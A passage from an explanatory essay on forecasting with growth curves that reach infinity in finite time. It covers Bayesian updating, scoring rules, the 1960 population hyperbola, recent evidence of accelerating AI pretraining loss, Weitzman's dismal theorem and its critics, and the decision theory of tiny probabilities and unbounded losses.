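| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 33% |
| Doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 9% |
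| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 1% |

If progress comes in doublings, the observer can decide only when about 9% of the expected time remains. Small steps let the observer decide much earlier, but Li and colleagues concede that step size has no direct counterpart in real data. In the running example, the singular date is about ten years away and each step is a doubling, so ℓ is 0.1. The formula then gives about 15 doublings, which leaves a little over two years.

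Real observers know less. If the initial pace is unknown, Li and colleagues expect the observer to need about 1.59 times as many improvements, though they haven't proved it. For doublings, that would mean about 14 improvements, with around two weeks left. If the strength of the acceleration is unknown, no fixed number of observations guarantees detection, because a weak enough acceleration would escape notice. In their model, even an acceleration that weak leads to infinity.

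Someone who tests again after every improvement also needs a stricter standard, since each test is another chance of a false alarm. The only alternative in the theorem is steady exponential growth. Correctly rejecting it shows that progress accelerated, which is equally true on titotal's quadexp curve.

### Updating on one finite observation

Suppose an observer measures y at time t and finds a finite value. Bayes' rule then gives

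new odds = old odds × P(tc > t) × f2(y)/f1(y)

where the odds are those of the singular curve against the exponential. P(tc > t) is the chance the singular curve gave to being finite at time t. The last factor is the ordinary likelihood ratio, with f2(y) the density of the observed value under the singular curve, given that it is finite, and f1(y) the density under the exponential. The observation also rules out every singular date up to t.

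In the running example, the singular curve starts with odds of 1 to 9. By year 8, it has a 70% chance of still being finite. The table shows its weight after different observations in that year, assuming the singular curve's finite values have the same factor-of-2 error as the exponential's.

| What the observer learns in year 8 | Weight of the singular curve |
|---|---|
| Only that y is finite | 7.2% |
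| y = 256 | 0.002% |
| y = 1,000 | 2.8% |
| y = 2,000 | 58% |

For y = 2,000, the likelihood ratio is 17.9. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 0.7 for survival and by 17.9 gives odds of about 1.4, or a weight of 58%. Survival itself is weak evidence here, and nearly all of the change in the odds comes from the size of y. If y were 256, which is on the exponential's central path, the singular curve's weight would fall to nearly zero.

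The singular curve's weight and the probability of reaching infinity by a given date can move in opposite directions. After y = 2,000 is observed, the singular curve has nearly six times its original weight, but the probability of reaching infinity by year 10 has dropped from 5% to less than one in a million, because any curve due to reach infinity by then would already have been far above 2,000. About 84% of the singular curve's remaining probability is on dates after year 13.

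An observer who learns only that y is finite should not feel much safer as the years pass. The curve's weight falls, but the remaining possible singular dates span a shorter period, so the chance that the singular date falls within the next year stays close to 1% from year 5 to year 14.

Nobody can record an infinite value of population or output, so P(tc > t), the probability that the singular curve reaches infinity after time t, can only lower that curve's odds or leave them unchanged. The curve can gain odds only through its finite values, which curves that bend later can match.

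### Scoring a forecast that includes infinity

Some forecasters choose the weights that would have scored best in the past. Those weights depend on the scoring rule.

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the density the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. It works for any finite outcome, whatever probability the forecast put at infinity. If y turns out to be 1,024 in year 10, the mixture in the running example scores about 0.1 worse than the exponential alone, because it gave the exponential only 90% of the weight. If y turns out to be a million, the mixture scores about 45 better. Differences in this score are the logarithms of the likelihood ratios in Bayes' rule, so the data favor the same curve under both methods.

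The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is another common choice, and it breaks down. For an outcome y it is

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

where the second term is 1 for levels z at or above the outcome and 0 below it. At each level, the forecast pays the square of the error in its probability of exceeding that level. With 5% at infinity, F never rises above 0.95, so every level above the outcome costs at least 0.0025. There is no end to those levels, and the score is infinite. A forecaster who chose weights to minimize the CRPS would therefore give the singular curve a weight of zero as soon as it put any probability at infinity, however well it had fitted the data.

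Capping the levels at a million makes the score finite but not sensible. If y is 1,024, the exponential alone scores about 177 and the mixture scores more than 5,700, a difference that comes mostly from the cap.

Removing the infinite outcomes may not be enough either. If the chance of exceeding z falls as z^(−a), the penalty at each level falls as z^(−2a), and the total is finite only if the tail index a is above 1/2. This condition is weaker than the one for a finite mean. The surviving draws at Roodman's exponent of 0.55 barely meet it, and those in the running example, with an index of 0.144, don't. An exponential whose variance is estimated from past data also fails, because its Student-t errors give it a tail heavier than any power law. A simulation can give a finite total even when the true total is infinite, just as it can give a finite mean when the true mean is infinite.

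Epidemiologists have a related problem because case counts grow multiplicatively and the largest outbreaks dominate an average score. Bosse and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend transforming both forecast and outcome before applying the CRPS. With logarithms, the score roughly measures relative error and reflects how well a forecast captured the growth rate. Forecasters still get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, because the transformation preserves the order of values.

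Scoring European COVID-19 forecasts on a logarithmic scale changed the ranking of the models. It penalized forecasts more for missing the start of a rise and less for continuing to climb after a peak. That smaller penalty matters to a forecaster who wants to know whether a singular curve will overshoot.

As with the mean, logarithms fix the power-law tail but not the probability at infinity, because the logarithmic scale has no end either. Only a bounded scale solves both problems. One example is y/(y + 1,000), which maps infinity to 1 and keeps the score from exceeding 1. The constant determines which levels affect the score most. With 1,000, half of the scale covers values below 1,000, and everything above a million takes up only about a thousandth of it.

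### The hyperbola of 1960

World population has provided the longest test of a singular forecast. Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that von Foerster and two colleagues fitted their curve to 24 historical estimates. The exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the trio's paper gave the date an error of plus or minus five and a half years.

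On a hyperbola, the next doubling takes half of the time left before the curve reaches infinity. In late 1960, 66 years were left, so the next doubling would take 33 years. According to Shendruk, the formula implied a doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The forecast did well for decades. Population was about 3 billion when the paper appeared, so the hyperbola reached 6 billion in November 1993, while the real population reached it around 1999. Alan MacEachern, a historian whom Gibbs interviewed, described the projections as relatively accurate through the 1980s and said the trouble began around 1993.

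The hyperbola's error showed up in growth rates earlier than in totals. The hyperbola's growth rate is one divided by the years left until it reaches infinity, or about 1.7% in 1968, when actual growth peaked at 2.1%. Because actual growth had been faster than the curve's, the predicted and actual totals stayed close for years after the slowdown began. The hyperbola's rate reached 2.1% in 1979, when actual growth had been slowing for a decade. The rates therefore diverged at least 14 years before the totals visibly did. A forecaster who scored only the totals would still have been raising the hyperbola's weight in the 1980s.

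Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Two thousand years of population totals contained no sign of that choice.

The passing of 13 November 2026 is only weak evidence against the curve. If the error of five and a half years is a standard deviation, the forecast implied a 50% chance that population would still be finite on that day, so the curve's odds only halve. The size of the population is much stronger evidence. A hyperbola through 3 billion in 1960 would put today's population at about 39 billion even if it reached infinity in May 2032, the late end of the stated range, but the actual population is a little over 8 billion.

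### Faster-falling loss in 2026

The best recent evidence of acceleration in AI comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which analyses 13 models released since 2022 that OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

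This is strong evidence against a single straight trend, but the fitted line consists of two straight segments. On a singular curve, growth would keep accelerating with every gain. One change of slope can't show whether the new slope is getting steeper, and the growth exponent depends on that. Loss also can't fall below its value under perfect prediction, so if anything reached infinity, it would have to be some other quantity, and a forecaster would need a rule for converting loss into it.

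A one-time catch-up could also have produced the kink. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing power it already had. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat.

The data partly support it. From February to November 2026, the fitted line falls by about 0.12, while two years at the old pace would account for only 0.044. But the old pace includes the stalled years, so it probably understates how much research was waiting to be used. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Part of the sevenfold ratio is therefore due to an unusually slow baseline.

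Mowshowitz also reports Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A second company's data may help. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), released the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

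Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. METR researchers have hypothesized that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Those measures have also had breaks in their trends, at other times. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated around when reasoning models arrived, but a single straight trend fitted best on one of its four measures. That measure allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions.

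A comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) breaks the trend down by company. The rate of improvement roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, and each company's trend was nearly a straight line before and after the change. nostalgebraist argues that neither change needs to have come from AI speeding up its own development if the same new training method reached the two companies a year apart.

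Leaving other explanations for an acceleration, such as a one-time speedup, out of a mixture inflates the singular curve's weight. Suppose a forecaster starts with 90% on an exponential and 10% on a singular curve, then sees an acceleration that is ten times as likely under the singular curve. The singular curve's weight rises to 53%. If the forecaster had instead started with 80% on the exponential, 10% on the singular curve and 10% on a one-time speedup that explains the data as well as the singular curve does, the same evidence would raise the singular curve and the speedup to only 36% each.

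*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the case for more weight. Cotra read METR's assessment of Anthropic as showing that the company had already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the earlier pace that is plausibly due to AI. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A singular curve would produce a doubled pace as it rises, but so would a one-time jump in pace, so the conclusion depends on whether the acceleration compounds.

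Evidence about the feedback loop is a more direct guide to how much weight the curve deserves than the shape of a trend. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. With computing power held fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if the loop as a whole is strong enough.

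Davidson concluded from METR's assessment that the labor stage was much stronger than expected, the last stage somewhat stronger, and the middle stage about as strong as expected. Research had roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments, which rules out the strictest claims that such a shortage would hold it back. A shortage could still occur at higher speeds, which Davidson had always considered more plausible, and could bend the curve before the singular date.

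## When does a small model weight decide what to do?

A small model weight can dominate a decision based on the mean, even without a singular curve. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure that a quantity will double every year and gives the other 1% to an exponential that doubles every six months. Both curves start at 1. Their growth rates are 0.693 and 1.386 a year, a difference of 0.693. The two curves contribute equally to the mean when

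0.01·e^(1.386t) = 0.99·e^(0.693t)

which gives

t = ln(99)/0.693 = 6.6 years

By year 10, the slower curve has reached 1,024 and the faster one about a million. The weighted mean is about 11,500, and 91% of it comes from the faster curve, which has a weight of 1%.

A lower weight only postpones this crossover. For any weight w, it comes after ln((1 − w)/w) divided by the difference in growth rates. With a weight of one in a million, it comes after 19.9 years, only three times as long as with a 1% weight, which is 10,000 times larger. The difference in growth rates matters more. If the rates differ by only 0.02 a year, a curve with a 1% weight takes 230 years to dominate.

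In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman drew a similar conclusion about discount rates, which convert future money into present value. A forecaster who is unsure of the right rate should average the present values, and for a distant enough date nearly all of that average comes from the lowest rate. Suppose a rate of 5% a year has a 99% weight and a rate of 1% has a 1% weight. A payment of $1 million due in 200 years is worth $45 today at the higher rate and about $135,000 at the lower one. The weighted average is about $1,400, and 97% of it comes from the lower rate.

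### The break-even weight

A model with a small weight can dominate the mean forecast without deciding what to do, because the harm or benefit may not be proportional to the quantity being forecast. A forecaster can check whether the weight matters by calculating how large it must be to justify acting.

Suppose a precaution costs C and fully prevents a loss of L. The loss happens only if the singular curve is right, and then with probability p. The precaution avoids an expected loss of w·p·L, so it is worth buying when w is above

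C/(p·L)

With a cost of 1, a loss of 100 and p = 0.5, the break-even weight is 2%. The running example's 10% weight is well above that, as are the weights of about 5% and 45% in the dispute over METR's time horizons. The two sides of that dispute could disagree about the forecast and still make the same choice about this precaution.

The break-even weight falls to 1.3% if the damage begins once y passes a million, because the singular curve then gives a 76% chance of damage by year 10. If ordinary growth has a 1% chance of causing the same loss, the precaution is worth its cost at any weight above zero. If the precaution works only one time in ten, the break-even weight rises to 20%.

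A larger loss lowers the break-even weight in proportion. At a loss of a million, it is 2 in a million. If the loss grows with y and has no upper limit, the expected loss is infinite at any positive weight, so the break-even weight is zero. By this calculation, the precaution is then worth taking at any finite price, and so is every other precaution against the same loss.

### Infinity minus infinity

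Unbounded losses also make it hard to compare policies. Suppose one policy leaves a 5% chance of an infinite loss and another leaves a 1% chance. The second is safer, but both have an infinite expected loss, and subtracting one from the other gives no answer.

One solution is to cap the loss, compare the policies, and raise the cap. With a cap of M, the safer policy avoids an expected loss of 0.04·M. If it costs 1,000 more, it is better at every cap above 25,000, so the forecaster can prefer it without choosing a cap. This is called an overtaking criterion.

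The method can fail when a policy creates both unbounded gains and unbounded losses. Suppose faster development of some technology adds a 1% chance of an infinite benefit and a 1% chance of an infinite loss. If the forecaster caps benefits at 1 million and losses at 2 million, the policy lowers the expected value by 10,000. Swapping the caps raises it by 10,000. Raising both caps together makes these changes larger but doesn't show which pair of caps was right.

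In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, William Nordhaus (2010) applies a similar test to building rules. Planners might first consider only earthquakes that happen at least once a century, and ban building within 100 meters of a fault. They then repeat the analysis with progressively rarer earthquakes. If the distance levels off, they have an answer, but if it keeps growing, to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, no best policy exists. Nordhaus calls this second case strong tail dominance.

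Nordhaus also points out that an infinite expected loss doesn't always affect the choice of policy. If no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would do the same damage under every policy and could be left out of the comparison. It therefore helps to compare policies outcome by outcome before averaging.

### The dismal theorem

The best-known argument that extreme outcomes should dominate policy is the dismal theorem, from Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. It concerns very low consumption rather than very high output, but the mathematics is similar. The argument runs as follows:

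1. Consumption is 1 today and C in about two centuries, after subtracting damage from climate change. Its logarithm, Y, is uncertain.
2. People have constant relative risk aversion, η. An extra unit of consumption is then worth C^(−η), or e^(−ηY). If η is 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much.
3. The present value of one guaranteed extra unit in the future is the average of β·e^(−ηY), where β is a discount for time. If Y is normal with a known mean μ and standard deviation s, the average is finite, at β·e^(−ημ + η²s²/2).
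4. Nobody knows s, so people have to infer it from a finite number of observations. As with the exponential whose variance was unknown, Y then has a Student-t distribution and the average is infinite.
5. To make the average finite, Weitzman sets a floor under consumption, based on how much people would pay to reduce their risk of death. As that amount rises without limit, the floor approaches zero and the average rises without limit.

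Weitzman proves the result for a wide range of distributions, not just the normal, and for any finite amount of data. More data helps if the floor is fixed, because the average approaches its true value. But for any given amount of data, a low enough floor makes the average as large as one likes.

The average therefore depends heavily on the floor. With η = 2, Weitzman puts the floor at 1% of today's consumption if the value of a statistical life is 100 times annual consumption, and at 0.1% if the value is 1,000 times. Ignoring the discount for time, the average would be 1 if consumption stayed at today's level. A 1% chance of ending up at the floor adds 100 to the average in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

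Weitzman illustrates the theorem with rough estimates of a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He calls these estimates "unbelievably crude" and argues that the crudeness strengthens the case for concern, because doubt about the tail makes the tail heavy. He also argues that replacing the infinity with a cap does not solve the problem, because the answer then depends on a number that nobody understands well. Weitzman (2011) later said he was more committed to these basic ideas than to the technical details.

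### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus, who published a version of the reply as *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), accepts the mathematics but disputes the assumptions, including the choice of utility function. If η is above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000). Nordhaus thinks a realistic utility function would make near-zero consumption extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

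Nordhaus also argues that a heavy tail isn't enough. If the chance of consumption falling below a small fraction x of its normal level shrinks as x^a, the average of C^(−η) is finite whenever η is below a. Nordhaus estimated a from ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, and got 4.2 for all large declines and 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. Taking 3 as typical, he concluded that the infinity would require a risk aversion of at least 4, which is higher than people normally show.

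That threshold looks too high by one. Nordhaus's formula uses the exponent of the probability density, but the estimates are for the cumulative probability, whose exponent is one larger. The infinity therefore requires a risk aversion of only 3 with an estimate of 3, and about 2.4 with the estimate for the worst declines, not far above the 2 that Weitzman uses. National output since 1950 is also limited evidence about a global catastrophe over two centuries.

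Nordhaus's criticism of the temperature estimates is more convincing. Weitzman took the 95% quantile from each of 22 studies and averaged them, although the studies used different data and methods. Nordhaus argues that Weitzman should have combined the distributions before finding the quantile. One study had an infinite 95% quantile, which would have made the average infinite, so Weitzman replaced it with 8.2°C from another table. The same problem arises when a forecaster averages the quantiles of an exponential and a singular curve.

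Nordhaus uses 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that each doubling of carbon dioxide causes at most about 12°C of warming. Such a limit removes the infinity from a model in which temperature is the only source of extreme damage. Weitzman had already argued that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do.

### Millner's reply

Antony Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviews the criticisms and finds most of them less damaging than they seem. One criticism is that the theorem gives the value of only the first guaranteed unit of consumption sent to the future. Once society has guaranteed some consumption, future consumption can't fall below that amount, and further units have a finite value. It is then best to transfer some consumption to the future, but not all of it.

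Millner replies that no climate policy can guarantee consumption two centuries from now. In Millner's model, spending on emissions cuts only makes extreme warming less likely. For large T, the probability density of warming falls as T^(−g), and consumption falls as T^(−d). Expected utility is finite only if

g > 1 + d·(η − 1)

With g = 2, from a simple model of climate feedbacks, and d = 2, from one of Nordhaus's models, expected utility is finite only if risk aversion is below 1.5. With Weitzman's estimate of 6.7 for d, risk aversion has to be below 1.15. If no policy raises g enough, expected utility diverges under every policy. In that case, capping the temperature and then raising the cap leads to spending everything on emissions cuts, if it leads to any answer.

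Physics may still limit how hot the planet can get by a given date, because a more sensitive climate takes longer to warm fully. Millner accepts this but notes that consumption could reach zero at a finite temperature, which would bring the infinity back.

Millner also considers an exponential distribution as the starting belief about s, which removes the power-law tail. If Y is normally distributed, the average in the theorem would still not be finite, because the average for a given s grows as e^(η²s²/2), faster than any exponential decline in the probability of large s can offset.

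Millner considers the criticism of the utility function the strongest. A more flexible function gives finite results even with a heavy tail, and for plausible parameters the tail then has relatively little effect on policy. The problem becomes an ethical one about how bad a catastrophe is for society. Millner shows that a society's welfare function can be unbounded even if every member's utility is bounded, so asking individuals may not settle the question. The most risk-averse people can dominate the total even if there are very few of them.

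### Infinite output without infinite value

The same kind of utility function can make an infinite output harmless to the calculation. With constant relative risk aversion, the utility of consumption c is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1 − η)

for any η other than 1, and ū + ln(c) when η is 1. The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead, with the utility of death at zero. If η is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks toward zero as c grows, so utility never exceeds ū. With logarithmic utility, there is no upper limit.

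If y in the running example is consumption and η is 2, utility is ū − 1/y. It rises by 0.999 as y goes from 1 to 1,000, and by only another 0.001 from there to infinity. The 5% probability at infinity therefore has almost no effect on expected utility. With logarithmic utility, the same 5% makes expected utility infinite.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones uses this difference to ask how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. The working paper assumes that a year of life is worth six times annual consumption. If η is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, today's utility is 6 and the utility of infinite consumption is 7, only a sixth higher.

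In the main model, society can either go without AI, in which case consumption grows at 2% a year, or adopt it and take a one-time risk that everyone dies. If people survive, consumption either grows at 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion (η) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
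|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

If consumption would otherwise stay the same, going from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth would eventually provide part of that gain anyway, which with Jones's discounting halves the acceptable risk to one in 14, or 7.1%. With exactly logarithmic utility, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

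Jones assumes that AI is certain to bring infinite consumption if humanity survives. A forecaster can instead give that outcome a weight of 10% and assume that AI otherwise changes nothing. With η at 2, the acceptable risk then falls from 7.1% to about 0.8%, or to about 0.08% with a 1% weight. With logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk stays at 100% for any weight above zero, so a tiny weight can decide the question, but only because utility has no upper limit.

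Bounding the utility of consumption doesn't remove every infinity. Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk so much because it gives people more years to enjoy. When Jones also discounts the future less, the acceptable risk rises above 90% even with η at 3. As the effective discount rate approaches zero, the value of adopting AI becomes infinite.

The function also has no lower limit when η is 1 or more, unless the forecaster adds a floor, as Weitzman did. This matters if a predicted infinity could mean a collapse, as Roodman suggests. With η at 2, moving the running example's 5% weight from infinity to a thousandth of today's consumption would lower expected utility by about 50, while rising from today's consumption to infinity adds only 1.

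### The dispute over tiny probabilities

Whether utility should have limits is an old question. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and receives 2^n dollars if that happens on toss n. The player has a one-half chance of $2, a one-quarter chance of $4, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected payout, so the expected payout is infinite, but most people would pay little to play.

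Logarithmic utility makes this game worth only $4 to someone with no other money. But a game with prizes of e^(2^n) dollars has infinite expected logarithmic utility. Millner cites Karl Menger's 1934 proof that every unbounded utility function gives some game infinite expected utility.

Every prize in these games is finite, but the game is worth more than any of them, so a player who has just won a prize, however large, would pay to give it back and play again. This strange result supports bounded utility. In the running example, someone who values y itself would likewise exchange a known value of 10^18 for a new surviving draw from the singular curve, although 99.5% of such draws would be lower.

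Bradley Monton instead proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Otherwise, Monton argues, people who maximize expected utility will sometimes pursue a very unlikely prize even when doing so is highly likely to leave them needlessly poor.

The effect of this rule depends on how the forecaster divides up the outcomes. In the running example, the chance that the singular date falls on any particular day is at most about 1 in 36,500. A forecaster who ignored every probability below 1 in 10,000 could therefore ignore every day, and with them the entire 10%. Ignoring a fixed share at the top of the distribution avoids this, but the share would have to be more than 5% to remove the infinity in year 10, and few people would call that a tiny probability.

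Wilkinson (2022) argues the opposite in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. Fanaticism is the view that for any sure gain and any probability above zero, there is a prize large enough that having that probability of winning it is better than the sure gain. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 to save one person from malaria or to fund research with a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson finds it counterintuitive to fund the research but argues that ruling this choice out has worse consequences.

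One of Wilkinson's arguments uses a series of trades. Most people would accept a 1% lower chance of success for a vastly larger prize. Someone who starts with a sure gain and accepts 10,000 such trades in a row ends up with about a 2 in 10^44 chance of success. Anyone who prefers the sure gain to that final gamble must refuse one of the trades, or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement overall.

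Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism makes choices depend on irrelevant events. Suppose the value of the world has an upper limit and each additional happy life adds less as the total approaches it. How much a future life counts then depends on how many happy lives there have already been, so a discovery about ancient Egypt could change whether a gamble today is worthwhile. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends this argument against its critics.

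To explain why fanaticism seems absurd, Wilkinson cites evidence that people handle small probabilities badly. Jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are a good reason to distrust an instinct to ignore a 1% weight, but a weaker reason to distrust instincts about probabilities such as 10^(−100), which nobody has experience judging.

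Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defends the intermediate position that reasonable people can differ, within limits, in how much weight they give to extreme long shots. For growth forecasts, the dispute matters most when the model weight is tiny, since a 5% chance of disaster justifies many precautions even if utility is bounded.

### The chance that the model is wrong

Very small weights have another problem, which is that the argument for them may be mistaken. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 in *Probing the Improbable*, using the safety of particle colliders as an example. The probability of a disaster is

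P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound)·P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed)·P(flawed)

Suppose the chance of disaster is 1 in 1 billion if a safety argument is sound and 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, the overall chance of disaster is about 1 in 1 million. Nearly all of that comes from the possible flaw, so lowering the 1 in 1 billion estimate would barely reduce the overall chance.

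A forecaster might give the singular curve no weight on the argument that feedback always takes some minimum time. If the forecaster sees a 5% chance that this argument fails, and would then give the curve a 20% weight, its weight should be 1% instead of zero. A 1% weight is too small to justify the precaution when the break-even weight is 2%, but it would be enough if the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, because the break-even weight would then be 0.2%.

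The forecaster still has to estimate how likely the argument is to fail and what would follow if it did, so this reasoning doesn't justify giving every frightening possibility an arbitrary weight. The same doubt applies to the singular curve's predictions, including the enormous finite values in its tail.

### Whether the choice changes

A forecaster rarely needs the exact weight or cap and can instead check whether the choice changes across the values that an informed person could defend. The table shows this check for a precaution that costs 1, with p at 0.5. The precaution is worth buying where the expected loss avoided is above 1.

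| Cap on the loss | Weight 1% | Weight 5% | Weight 10% | Weight 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 22.5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 25 | 50 | 225 |

If the loss is at least 1,000, everyone in the table should buy the precaution, even though their weights differ. If the loss is at most 100, the decision depends on the weight, so better evidence about the curve could be worth paying for. If people agree on a weight of 10% but disagree about the size of the loss, they should study the loss instead.

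The test should also include the utility function. In Jones's model with infinite consumption, a 10% risk of extinction is acceptable with nearly logarithmic utility but far too high when η is 2. More data on growth would not settle which utility function to use, because that choice depends on how much extra consumption is worth.

When the choice does change with the weight, a cheaper precaution may avoid the dispute. With a loss of 10, the full precaution has a break-even weight of 20%, so someone who gives the curve 5% would reject the precaution, while someone who gives the curve 45% would buy it. A partial precaution that costs 0.1 and prevents half the loss has a break-even weight of 4%, so both should buy it.
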